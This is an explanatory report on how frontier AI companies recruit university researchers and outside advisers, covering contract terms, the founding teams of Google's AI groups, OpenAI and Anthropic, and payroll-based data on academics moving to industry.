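# How frontier AI companies recruit academic researchers and external advisers

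## Who works for a frontier AI company, and on what terms?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies recruit heavily from universities, hiring both new doctoral graduates and established professors. They also work with people who never join the staff: advisers they consult, directors and trustees who hold formal powers over them, and outside organisations that test their models. How much any of these people can influence what a company builds and releases depends a good deal on the terms of their relationship with it, which vary more than job titles suggest.

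"Frontier" has no fixed meaning, because the best models are soon surpassed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its member companies' fees, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. That standard rises as models improve. Lawmakers wanted a definition that developers could check more easily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model by compute, the processing power used to train it. The model must have taken more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that found a way to train with much less compute could build a model that meets the Forum's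 definition but not California's.

On either definition, the leading group is small. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI research division is Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models. In China, AI capability is spread across dozens of firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

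These companies need people with two scarce skills. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters in small steps until its outputs fit the training data, and at the frontier the number of steps is enormous. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold; ten thousand such chips, never idle, would take nearly four months. Nobody can afford to repeat a run of that size until it comes out right, so researchers try ideas on small models and judge which results will hold on a large one. Engineers keep thousands of chips working on a single calculation even as some of them fail. Few people have done either job, and it is hard to gain the experience without access to the hardware. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, describes the data, specialised hardware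 and cloud computing behind modern AI as fixed costs that few academic institutions can match.

### What a professor has to give up

An academic career starts with a doctorate, several years of original research under a professor's supervision. In the United States it can take up to seven years, on a stipend of about $40,000 a year (Sternlicht, 2025, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*). Many graduates then take a postdoctoral post, a fixed-term research job in another researcher's group. Some go on to become assistant professors and spend several years on probation before the university grants them tenure or lets them go.

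A university can end a tenured post only on narrow grounds. Under one university's *Faculty Policies and Procedures Handbook*, if it releases a tenured professor because of a financial emergency or because it is cutting an academic area, it may not fill the position for three years unless it has first offered the job back. Professors' salaries average about $155,000, by Sternlicht's account, so the security is a large part of the reward. The other part is freedom, since a tenured professor largely picks the questions and publishes the answers without asking an employer.

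Professors who have this freedom are also responsible for students and postdocs. They apply to public agencies and foundations for grants, which pay for equipment, doctoral students and postdocs. The students need years of supervision, and they need to publish to get their next job. UC Davis' *Faculty Responsibility to Students* gives students and postdocs the right to communicate their findings freely and forbids anyone to delay the submission of a dissertation. A company that keeps its methods secret cannot easily promise the same, so a professor who brings students into company work faces a conflict between secrecy and their need to publish from the start.

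Universities let professors work elsewhere, within limits. Brandeis University's *Professional Activities Outside the University* requires a full-time professor to get the dean's approval before taking on any significant outside activity. A common allowance is one day a week of consulting, according to *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) from UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that do research together. To work more than that, a professor can ask for leave, split their time between the university and a company, or resign. A professor who resigns gives up tenure and, in most cases, their laboratory.

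### The ties, from most company control to least

People work for frontier AI companies under arrangements that differ in who pays them, who can end the arrangement, what they may publish, and whether they can block a company's decision. The entries below describe the usual terms, but individual contracts vary.

| Tie | Who pays | Who can end it | What the person may publish | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
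| Employee | Company, usually in salary and equity (shares or rights to shares) | Company or employee | What the company clears | None, unless the company delegates it |
| Professor on academic leave | Company, while the university salary stops | Company ends the job; university ends the leave | Company work only with clearance | As for an employee |
| Holder of a joint appointment | Both employers | Each employer, for its own part | University work freely; company work with clearance | As for an employee |
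| Funded fellow | Company, for a fixed term | Company, or the calendar | The project's results | None |
| Paid adviser | Company, by fee | Either side | Own research, minus anything confidential | None |
| Outside director | Company, usually by fee | Whoever elects the board | Very little about the company | One vote among several |
| Trustee | Depends on the trust's rules | Depends on the trust's rules | Very little about the company | Indirect, for example by electing directors |
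| Independent evaluator | Donors, governments or companies | Either side; the company controls access | Findings, minus redactions | None |

The company owns its employees' research and decides whether to publish it. Some senior staff can delay a release, but the company gave them that authority and can take it back. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the California act protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or breaches of the act. It does not give anyone the right to publish ordinary research results or stop a launch.

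Academic leave lets a professor work elsewhere and keep the right to return. Day to day it looks like employment, and the company may pay the professor directly while the university pays nothing. *Research and Export Control*, guidance from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, allows for this arrangement. Unlike ordinary employees, a professor who falls out with the company has a tenured post to return to.

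That protection is temporary. The University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025) limits a leave to one year and lets the university renew it for up to a year at a time "but not indefinitely". The professor remains a university employee throughout, subject to its rules on outside activities and intellectual property. The University of Maryland's policy (1991, last amended 2021) normally allows one year plus one extension. The provost's decision is final, and a professor who fails to return can lose the post.

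A joint appointment, in which one person holds both a university post and a company post, removes the deadline but makes the paperwork harder. The Computing Community Consortium (2019), which speaks for American computing researchers, found that such appointments often split the week evenly or left the university only one day. In one arrangement that SIUE describes, the university pays the whole salary and the company reimburses its share. According to UIDP (2020), an agreement has to settle points including tenure, the ability to publish, rights over data and the position of students.

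A joint appointment is most likely to cause friction over who owns the results. In UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021), which the professor and both employers sign, the university and the company each give up any claim to work that the professor does at the other or with the other's resources. The letter treats the two kinds of work as separate and has no rule for work that fits both descriptions, such as a method that the professor works out in a university office and then tests on the company's chips. This could easily happen, since a frontier experiment usually needs the company's chips.

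Fellowships are shorter and less restrictive about publication. Anthropic funds fellows for four months of safety research. Fellows choose among project ideas that Anthropic's researchers pitch, shape the work with a mentor, and aim to produce a public output such as a paper. For cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. Four months of the stipend came to more than a typical doctoral student gets in a year and a half. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, so they see few company secrets, which probably explains why Anthropic can be relaxed about publication. The company influences the research beforehand, by choosing which projects to offer.

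A paid adviser sells time and judgement, often within that one day a week, and the company is free to ignore the advice. Some companies gather their advisers into councils, which usually have no more power than individual advisers. Outside directors, who sit on the board but are not employees, have real power. They vote on company decisions, so a majority of directors can stop one, and the chief executive cannot normally dismiss a director alone. Trustees belong to a separate body with legal rights over the company. If those rights include electing directors, the trustees can change who makes the company's decisions, though they don't make those decisions themselves.

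The independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the company's models or safety measures and reports the findings. It comes last in the table because the company controls it least. This independence does not in itself give the evaluator power over the company, and it has no vote.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, shows how independent of AI companies an outside group can be. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies. But it accepts free use of the companies' models and depends on the companies for nonpublic information. For its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its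 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such access requires confidentiality. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

An evaluator can depend on AI companies without taking their money. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could drop out silently and ask for redactions. METR showed them a draft a week before publication to give notice, not to seek approval. It kept the final say over the text, but it acknowledged setting a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

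Other evaluators may find even METR's position hard to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable to sustain the field and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Pooling the money would weaken the financial tie between any one evaluator and any one company, but the industry would then be paying for its own inspection.

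The companies do not support giving outside assessors the power to block a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* states that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes "but do not replace" them, and it lets developers choose when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. California's act, as reproduced in AGORA, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but not to wait for an evaluator's agreement. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill's drafters had earlier dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

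### One professor under four contracts

Suppose a tenured computer science professor with two grants and four doctoral students designs tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. She becomes convinced that a company's main safety test misses a serious fault in a model due for release next month.

Suppose first that she is a paid adviser. The university pays her salary and the company's fee is a useful extra, so she can be blunt. The company may release the model against her advice, and it may decline to renew her contract. She cannot publish what she saw in confidence, but she can publish the general weakness in that kind of test if she demonstrates it at the university, on public models, with her students' names on the paper.

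A professor who takes a joint appointment gets much more access to the company's model, but she still has no vote on its release. Half her income now comes from the company. She can run the experiment that settles a research question, but she runs it on the company's chips, so the company has a claim to the result. If one of her students helped, the student may be unable to include that work in a dissertation.

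If she is on leave from her university, she works at the company full-time and may lead the team that runs the test. Nobody else involved knows more about the fault. All her pay comes from the company, including shares that she will forfeit if she leaves before they vest, and her managers decide whether to disclose the finding outside the company. If they overrule her, she can resign and be teaching again by the autumn, provided that her leave has not run out, but she will still be bound by her confidentiality agreement.

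Years later she joins the board as an outside director. The company pays her a fee, and the executives whose plans she questions cannot remove her by themselves. For the first time she can vote against a release, and the board can block it if enough other directors vote with her. But she no longer runs the tests, so she hears about the fault only if somebody brings it to the board.

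## How were the first research teams assembled?

Deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, trains layered networks of simple calculating units on examples instead of having programmers write out rules. In the early 2010s, most people who were good at it worked in universities or had just left them. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the technique's originators, estimated that the world had about 50 experts, many of them still graduate students. Companies that wanted a team had to recruit from a few professors and their students, which Google did by buying the start-ups they had formed.

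### Google buys two groups whole

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto formed DNNresearch with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, after the three had built AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network. The company had no products, but Hinton had realised that technology firms would pay far more for a start-up than for a few academic hires, so he put it up for auction. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, places the sale in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind all bid. By Coinlive's account, the price opened at $12 million and reached $44 million within hours, or nearly $15 million a person. Google won and completed the purchase in 2013.

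Google offered Hinton money and more computing power than any university could. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

The next purchase was DeepMind, which had lost the auction. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million or more (The Conversation gives the figure in pounds, which would make the price much higher) and promised it an ethics board. DeepMind had about 50 staff and had released no product. Bengio thought that about a dozen of the world's 50 deep-learning experts worked there, and that this was the main reason for the purchase. If he was right, Google paid more than $33 million per expert, over twice the rate for Hinton's trio. But Bengio was judging from outside, and DeepMind also had research results to offer. A month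 earlier, its researchers had published a paper on software that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen alone and beat an expert human at three of them.

Facebook started a deep-learning team in September 2013 and recruited Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, to build and run it. His colleague Rob Fergus also joined. Baidu put Andrew Ng, of Stanford, in charge of its research, and DeepMind, now part of Google, hired the academic Nando de Freitas. Of the three scientists usually credited with originating deep learning, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, only Bengio had turned the companies down. He planned to expand his group from four graduate students to 15, partly with grants from companies that expected to run out of recruits.

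### OpenAI hires from a list

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI". He wanted someone other than Google to build the technology first, and he thought he could get many of the top 50 or so people to work on it. By June he planned to start with seven to ten. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and they show more of the recruiting than companies usually disclose.

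Greg Brockman did most of the work of assembling OpenAI's first team. He had been chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company, and was new to AI. In *My path to OpenAI*, he describes learning the subject from an introductory book and from material that two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had recommended. That summer Altman set up a dinner in Menlo Park, California. The guests included Brockman, Musk, Amodei, Olah, the researcher Paul Christiano, and Sutskever, who by then worked at Google. They concluded that an organisation meant to make AI beneficial had to be a non-profit and work at the cutting edge, which required the best researchers. They decided it was, in Brockman's words, "not obviously impossible" for a new laboratory to get them. Brockman volunteered to work on it full-time and started the next day.

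Of the four AI researchers Brockman names as guests at the dinner, only Sutskever was on the staff when OpenAI launched in December. Amodei joined Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, in October 2015 and moved to OpenAI the following July, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a Salford Business School study of how the leading models came about.

To find the rest, Brockman met Bengio and drew up a list of the best researchers. Andrej Karpathy, one of the recruits, gave a consistent account in the week after the launch. He told Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, that Brockman had asked around the field about who was doing good work and "ended up rounding us up". Brockman could not yet judge researchers himself, so he relied on people who could. Bengio was a good person to ask because he knew nearly everyone and had no company team of his own to fill. Bengio also became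 one of OpenAI's five founding advisers.

*Introducing OpenAI* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015) names nine staff including Brockman himself, although the usual story is that he hired nine people from the list. Sutskever was research director. Several of the others were just starting their careers. John Schulman had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, as Fortune (2024) reported, and Karpathy was a doctoral candidate at Stanford. Wojciech Zaremba was still completing his doctorate at New York University under LeCun and Fergus, the two professors Facebook had hired. He had also interned at Facebook, but joined OpenAI instead.

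New graduates were easier to recruit than their supervisors because they had no tenure or laboratory to give up. On launch day, Musk advised the new team to look even younger, for brilliant people who had not finished a degree: "Better to have them join before they achieve a breakthrough."

### What the recruits were promised

Three days before OpenAI announced its launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. He had already pushed to announce $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The launch post said that $1 billion had been committed and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By 2021, OpenAI had received about $133 million.

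The post also promised that OpenAI would not need to make a profit and would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. This appealed to people used to university life, and Karpathy told Fan that he had got into trouble for sharing too much from inside companies. But Karpathy also called the name "OpenAI" a misnomer, because the laboratory would share by default but had no obligation to share everything. On an early mission page, OpenAI ruled out secrecy for private benefit but said it expected some secrecy for safety.

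Three weeks after the launch, Sutskever went further in a private message to Musk, Altman and Brockman. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer and that it would be "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for the time being. Musk replied "Yup". So at least two of the project's leaders regarded full openness as temporary while they were using it to hire.

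When a dispute over what the founders had promised Musk later went to trial, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that there was no record of any promise to him to stay a non-profit forever or to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle how binding the early promises were. A donor like Musk may also have relied on different promises than a doctoral student did.

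Established companies fought to keep their researchers. On launch day Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and had been cornering people at the field's main conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Sutskever had therefore committed only shortly before the announcement that named him research director. Who persuaded him is still in dispute. At the 2026 trial Musk claimed a central role and Brockman gave a different account, according to Local News Matters. The launch-day emails are consistent with either version, since they show Musk offering to phone anyone who seemed uncertain and Altman reporting Sutskever's answer.

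The rival offers were large enough to delay the announcement, according to Wired's *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*. Zaremba told the magazine that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value. He suspected that the bidders wanted to stop OpenAI from existing as much as they wanted to hire him, which made him more inclined to join.

His account is good evidence that the mission mattered to him, though he gave it afterwards, as an OpenAI employee, and nobody interviewed the people who accepted competing offers. Altman and Brockman did not rely on the mission alone. The day after the launch, they raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

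OpenAI had 55 staff by July 2017, and Sutskever wanted 200 by January 2020, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. In February 2016 he had argued that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive computing clusters mattered less, but in June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He thought that academic groups had been able to compete with Google when a big cluster only let a company run more experiments, but that clusters now made larger experiments possible too.

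Clusters on that scale cost far more than OpenAI's donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff equity, as its rivals did. By then its results and existing staff could attract new researchers, and it depended less on the promise that had helped bring in the first ones.

### Anthropic, xAI and the companies since 2024

Between them, Anthropic's founders knew how to build a frontier model and plan the next one, and they had already done so together at OpenAI. A group of senior staff left OpenAI between December 2020 and February 2021 to start the company, and Fletcher and Khan name eight of them. Dario Amodei had led research, and his sister Daniela had led safety and policy. Tom Brown was lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable language model at the time. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on scaling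 laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, training data and compute grow. The others were Chris Olah, Jack Clark and Ben Mann.

Fletcher and Khan attribute the departure entirely to disagreement over OpenAI's approach to safety. A shared conviction would make it easier for eight people to resign, but so would knowing that seven colleagues were leaving too. Anthropic then attracted others who left OpenAI over similar concerns. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future, more capable systems, joined in 2024. Schulman followed that August but had left by the next February.

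Musk started xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. He hired people with experience at several laboratories, including Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind, left for OpenAI and then returned, and Kyle Kosic, who had been an engineer at OpenAI. Kosic went back to OpenAI after a year, and Babuschkin left xAI in 2025. Fletcher and Khan argue that xAI's founders lacked a shared research programme like the one Anthropic's founders had. Their evidence is thin, since they discuss only these two recruits, but the companies did begin differently, because Musk brought the money and fame to xAI and the researchers had to become a team after they arrived.

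Since 2024 well-known researchers have increasingly started companies on the strength of their own reputations:

- **Safe Superintelligence.** Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, with the aim of building a safe superintelligence before selling anything.
- **Thinking Machines Lab.** Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with a group that had largely worked on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models. Schulman became chief scientist. By July investors had put in $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion.
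- **AMI Labs.** LeCun founded it after 12 years at Meta, as Facebook's parent is now called. He is sceptical that making today's language models larger will lead to general intelligence, and wants to try other designs.

OpenAI had wanted to hire Andrew Tulloch, a member of Murati's group, for years. In February 2016, when Tulloch was at Facebook, Brockman told Musk that Tulloch was very close to saying yes but worried about the pay cut. Tulloch eventually worked at OpenAI, then left for Thinking Machines.

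### Did the founders come from Google Brain?

Fletcher and Khan call Google Brain the "primary incubator" of the researchers behind the frontier models, a role they date from 2013 to 2022. They also describe OpenAI as substantially made up of people from Google Brain. Brain researchers contributed heavily to *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models. Ashish Vaswani and Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper, later founded their own companies.

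The claim about founders is weaker. The table's nine OpenAI names come from its launch post, and the other names come from Fletcher and Khan's chapter on people. The table then counts those who, according to the chapter, were at Google Brain before their company began.

| Company | Founders or founding staff named | Earlier at Google Brain |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 1 (Sutskever) |
| Anthropic | 8 | 2 (Dario Amodei, Olah) |
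| xAI | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 7 | 3 (Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz) |

Schulman appears twice, so the total is six people out of 29, about a fifth. The true number may be higher, because Fletcher and Khan do not give everyone's full career. Even so, only one of OpenAI's nine had clearly come from Brain, and many of the Brain researchers Fletcher and Khan mention joined OpenAI later. The three founders of Mistral, a French company, came from DeepMind and Meta.

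Their method cannot settle the question. They map about 60 people in leading roles and about 40 organisations, working backwards from successful products, and state no rule for choosing the people. Someone who spent years at Brain and founded nothing is unlikely to appear, as is a founder whose company failed. The map's links also mix jobs with research collaborations and investments, so an organisation can look central for reasons unrelated to hiring.

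Brain employed so many of the field's researchers that it would have produced many founders even if working there made nobody likelier to become one. A fair test would take everyone who worked at Brain, DeepMind, Meta and the main university groups in a given year and compare how many from each went on to found frontier companies. Simply counting founders who worked at Brain also treats Amodei, who spent nine months there, the same as Olah, who stayed about three years. Starting the history at Brain also leaves out the role of universities. Sutskever, for example, went to Google because it bought his professor's company.

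### DeepSeek and the home-grown team

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American competitors in early 2025, recruited largely outside this circle, mostly from Chinese universities. This suggests that a company could build a model close to the frontier with few veterans of OpenAI or Google. But DeepSeek started later, when its researchers could learn a good deal from published papers and openly released models. In 2012, much of that knowledge was still known mainly to Hinton's students.

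### Why one name brings the next

Karpathy told Fan that he joined OpenAI because he had heard who else was on the team. A friend of his described Brockman's recruiting as "storming the temple". Researchers can judge the people already at a new laboratory more easily than they can predict whether it will produce anything, so each respected recruit makes the next one easier to get. This helps explain why Musk was so anxious about Sutskever on launch day.

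However, a lab has to maintain its reputation. Within ten weeks of the launch, Musk was telling his colleagues that OpenAI had to achieve something significant enough in the next six to nine months to make key talent around the world take notice.

The same attachments can also lead people to leave a team together. Murati's company, Thinking Machines, had raised $2 billion largely because of who worked there. In January 2026, within a year of its founding, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz of the founding team returned to OpenAI together. Fortune (2026) reported that Metz and Schoenholz would work under Zoph.

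## How many academics leave for industry, and who are they?

The founders and first recruits of the frontier companies are easy to trace because they became famous. They are a poor guide to how many academics leave universities, because researchers who turned a company down or went to work for an insurer are rarely profiled. Measuring how many leave requires a long list of academics, most of them obscure, and a record of where each one worked next.

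*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. By the end of that period, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers were moving to industry each year, up from 2.2% around 2010. Most of those who moved were under 40. The study counts doctoral students on a university's payroll as academics, so the figure includes people who never held a professorship.

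### Matching papers to payrolls

Many earlier studies tracked researchers through their publications, but people who join companies publish less, and those who stop disappear from the record just after they move. Akcigit and colleagues instead used a Census Bureau jobs database, which draws on state unemployment insurance records and covers over 95% of private-sector employment. It records each person's employer and earnings every quarter, whether or not they publish.

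Payroll records don't identify scientists, however, so the researchers had to link them to Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue of academic papers. They searched for people with an author's name living within 50 miles of the author's institution, which often produced several candidates. They then found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers and looked for a job that one of the candidates had held there within two years of the paper's publication. If five people called Wei Chen live near a university and only one was on its payroll at the right time, that one is probably the author.

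The procedure matched 63% of paper-author pairs. It misses people who live far from the institution they list, and it has trouble matching the 16% of authors whose first or last name the catalogue gives only as an initial.

The data count a person as a researcher from their first paper. They count as an AI researcher if the field they have published in most is one of seven: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. This definition includes some people a frontier company would never consider hiring, such as a specialist in optimising delivery routes. It excludes engineers who never publish, and physicists and economists who now join AI companies after a career in another field.

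The definitions of the two sectors matter even more. An academic is someone whose main job is at a college, university or professional school, or at a business or computer training school. "Industry" is every other employer in the database, including hospitals and banks. A doctoral student with one published paper and a paid teaching post therefore counts as an academic, and taking a first job at Google counts as leaving academia.

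The main job is the one that pays the most, so a professor on academic leave whose university salary has stopped counts as having left. So does a professor with a joint appointment if the company pays the larger part of the salary.

### Thirty-four in a thousand

The transition rate is the share of academic researchers who move to a job outside academia in a given period. Akcigit and colleagues calculate it as follows:

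*transition rate = researchers now in industry who worked in academia within the previous three quarters ÷ all researchers who worked in academia within the previous three quarters*

In 2021, about 34 of every 1,000 AI researchers with university jobs moved to industry. The rate was 22 per 1,000 in 2010 and about 14 per 1,000 a year in the early 2000s.

In 2021 the rate was six times as high for researchers under 40 (6.6%) as for everyone else (1.1%). For those rates to average 3.4%, about 420 of the 1,000 researchers must be under 40. That group would account for roughly 28 of the 34 departures, and the 580 older researchers for the other six.

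The study matched about 12,000 academic AI researchers in 2020 and 2021, which implies some 400 departures a year, around 75 of them by people aged 40 or over. The real numbers must be higher, because the matching misses many authors. Even so, 75 experienced researchers a year is a small loss across all the country's universities, though it would matter a good deal if they were the best researchers.

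About 70% of those who left, or roughly 24 of the 34, were still in industry within five years. Akcigit and colleagues take this as a sign that the moves are durable, and for the group as a whole they are. But the group combines new graduates with professors on leave, who have university posts to return to, so the figure for professors alone could be quite different.

Industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Academia and industry both grew, but industry grew faster. The number of academic AI researchers in the data rose from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 in 2020 and 2021, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500.

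Payroll records show no university job for most industry researchers. Over the whole period, 28,000 of the 42,000 people in the data worked in industry at some point and 20,500 worked in academia, so about 6,500 worked in both. The other 21,500 industry researchers, roughly three-quarters of the 28,000, never appear in a university job. Universities surely trained many of them, but the records miss some doctoral stipends and people who studied abroad. Still, the growth of AI research in companies owes much more to people who started their careers there than to academics who left universities.

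### Where they go and what they earn

Academics under 30 who leave mostly go to firms in information or in professional and technical services, a category that includes much of the software business. Those over 45 are much less likely to join an information company and tend to go into health care. The fact that an older AI researcher has left academia is therefore weak evidence that an AI company hired them.

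Akcigit and colleagues also distinguish moves to "incumbents", firms more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees, from moves to all other firms. For researchers under 40, the annual rate of moves to incumbents rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate for other firms stayed at 2.6%. The researchers link the change to the transformer, which Google published that year and which gave an advantage to companies with a lot of data and compute.

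That may be right, but the age limit complicates it. Google was founded in 1998, so if the study recalculates each firm's age every year, Google and its recruits moved into the incumbent group in 2018. That change alone would have lowered the rate for other firms, but their rate didn't fall, so reclassification is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count as incumbents at any time in the data.

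The industry workforce became younger and more international. Its median age fell from 39 to 37, while in academia it stayed at 42. The share born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, while the shares born in China and India rose. The number of American-born researchers in industry still grew by about 4,300. Women's share rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry. Who works in each sector depends on hiring as well as departures, so these figures don't establish that men are more likely to leave academia.

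The pay gap between industry and academia widened most among the highest earners. For AI researchers, top 1% earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while in academia they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew by about 400%, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, compared with 75% for scientists in all fields.

These amounts are the pay level at which the top 1% begins, not the average pay of the top 1%. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that level by averaging the pay of 11 people around the 99th percentile, so that nobody can be identified. The amounts also leave out some wealth from equity, because the database records income from vested shares and exercised options, but not options that a researcher still holds or gains on shares after they vest.

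Most AI researchers in industry earned far less than this. From 2011 to 2021, men in industry averaged about $158,000 a year and women about $113,000. In academia, the averages were $93,000 for men and $77,000 for women.

Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% in real terms between 2001 and 2021. Professors' salaries probably did not fall that far. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that the field's growth brought in more doctoral students and adjunct teachers, whose low pay pulled the average down.

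Some academics worked for companies without leaving academia. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both figures barely changed among scientists in general. These figures cover only second jobs on a payroll, so they omit fees from consulting, the most common way for a professor to work for a company one day a week.

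### What changes after the move

People who leave for industry may differ from those who stay in ways that have nothing to do with industry. They may be more restless, for instance, or unhappy where they are. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compare them with academics who also changed jobs, but moved to another university. For each outcome, they estimate:

*effect = (change for those who moved to industry) − (change for those who moved between universities)*

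The researchers compare people of the same age and field in the same years, using moves between 2004 and 2018. Everyone in the sample had worked in academia for four years before the move, and those who went to industry stayed there for at least four. The researchers leave out the year just before the move, when people may already be winding down, and follow each outcome for three years afterwards.

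The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient *b* corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (*e*<sup>*b*</sup> − 1), where *e* is about 2.718. For papers, *b* is −1.04 and *e*<sup>−1.04</sup> is 0.353, which gives a fall of about 65%. The ranges in the table come from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome three years after the move | Coefficient | *e* to that power | Relative change | 95% range |
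|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers a year | −1.04 | 0.353 | −65% | −71% to −57% |
| Patents a year | 1.84 | 6.30 | +530% | about +120% to +1,700% |
| Earnings | 0.49 | 1.63 | +63% | +54% to +73% |

The fall in papers is the best supported of the research results. It grows from 25% in the year of the move to 49% a year later and 65% by the third year, as one would expect if people were still publishing work they had finished at the university. The chance of publishing anything in a given year drops by 30 percentage points from 65%, a fall of nearly half, although Akcigit and colleagues describe it as a third.

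The rise in patents looks large mainly because it starts so low. Before moving, these researchers averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years. A 6.3-fold increase would bring that to 0.38, or about one every two and a half years. Over the same period, a 65% fall would take them from 2.09 papers a year to 0.74, so they would lose more than one paper a year and gain about a third of a patent. The range for the patent estimate is wide enough that the true increase could be only a doubling.

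Before the move, people who went to industry earned about 37% less than those who changed universities, with average log earnings of 9.56 compared with 10.02. Adding the gain of 0.49 to the first group's average puts them only about 3% ahead. These starting averages don't account for age or field, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the typical person who left was a poorly paid junior researcher who caught up, rather than a professor who doubled an already good salary.

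The comparison can't rule out every other explanation. Some researchers may have moved to companies because they were tired of writing papers, and would have published less anywhere. The two groups' outcomes moved in parallel before the job changes, which is evidence against a long decline in interest but not a sudden one. The sample also includes only people who stayed in industry, so the comparison doesn't cover those who returned to academia.

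### Counts since 2021

The Census-linked data end in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared and when Anthropic was less than a year old. Because of this, and because "industry" is a broad category, the study can't show how many academics go to frontier AI companies. The newer counts address that question more directly but are much cruder.

Of the people who finished an AI doctorate in the United States in 2011, 40.9% took jobs in industry and 41.6% in academia, according to *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*. By 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia. The figures come from the 2024 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on AI, according to the newsletter *The Antibiotic Warning*.

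These are shares of first jobs, so 70.7% is not the share of academics who left, and it can't be compared directly with the transition rate. The shares also don't show how many graduates took each kind of job. If the number of graduates roughly doubled between 2011 and 2022, universities hired about as many of them as before. The first-job shares and the transition rate do overlap, since a graduate who had been on a university payroll and had published a paper would count in both.

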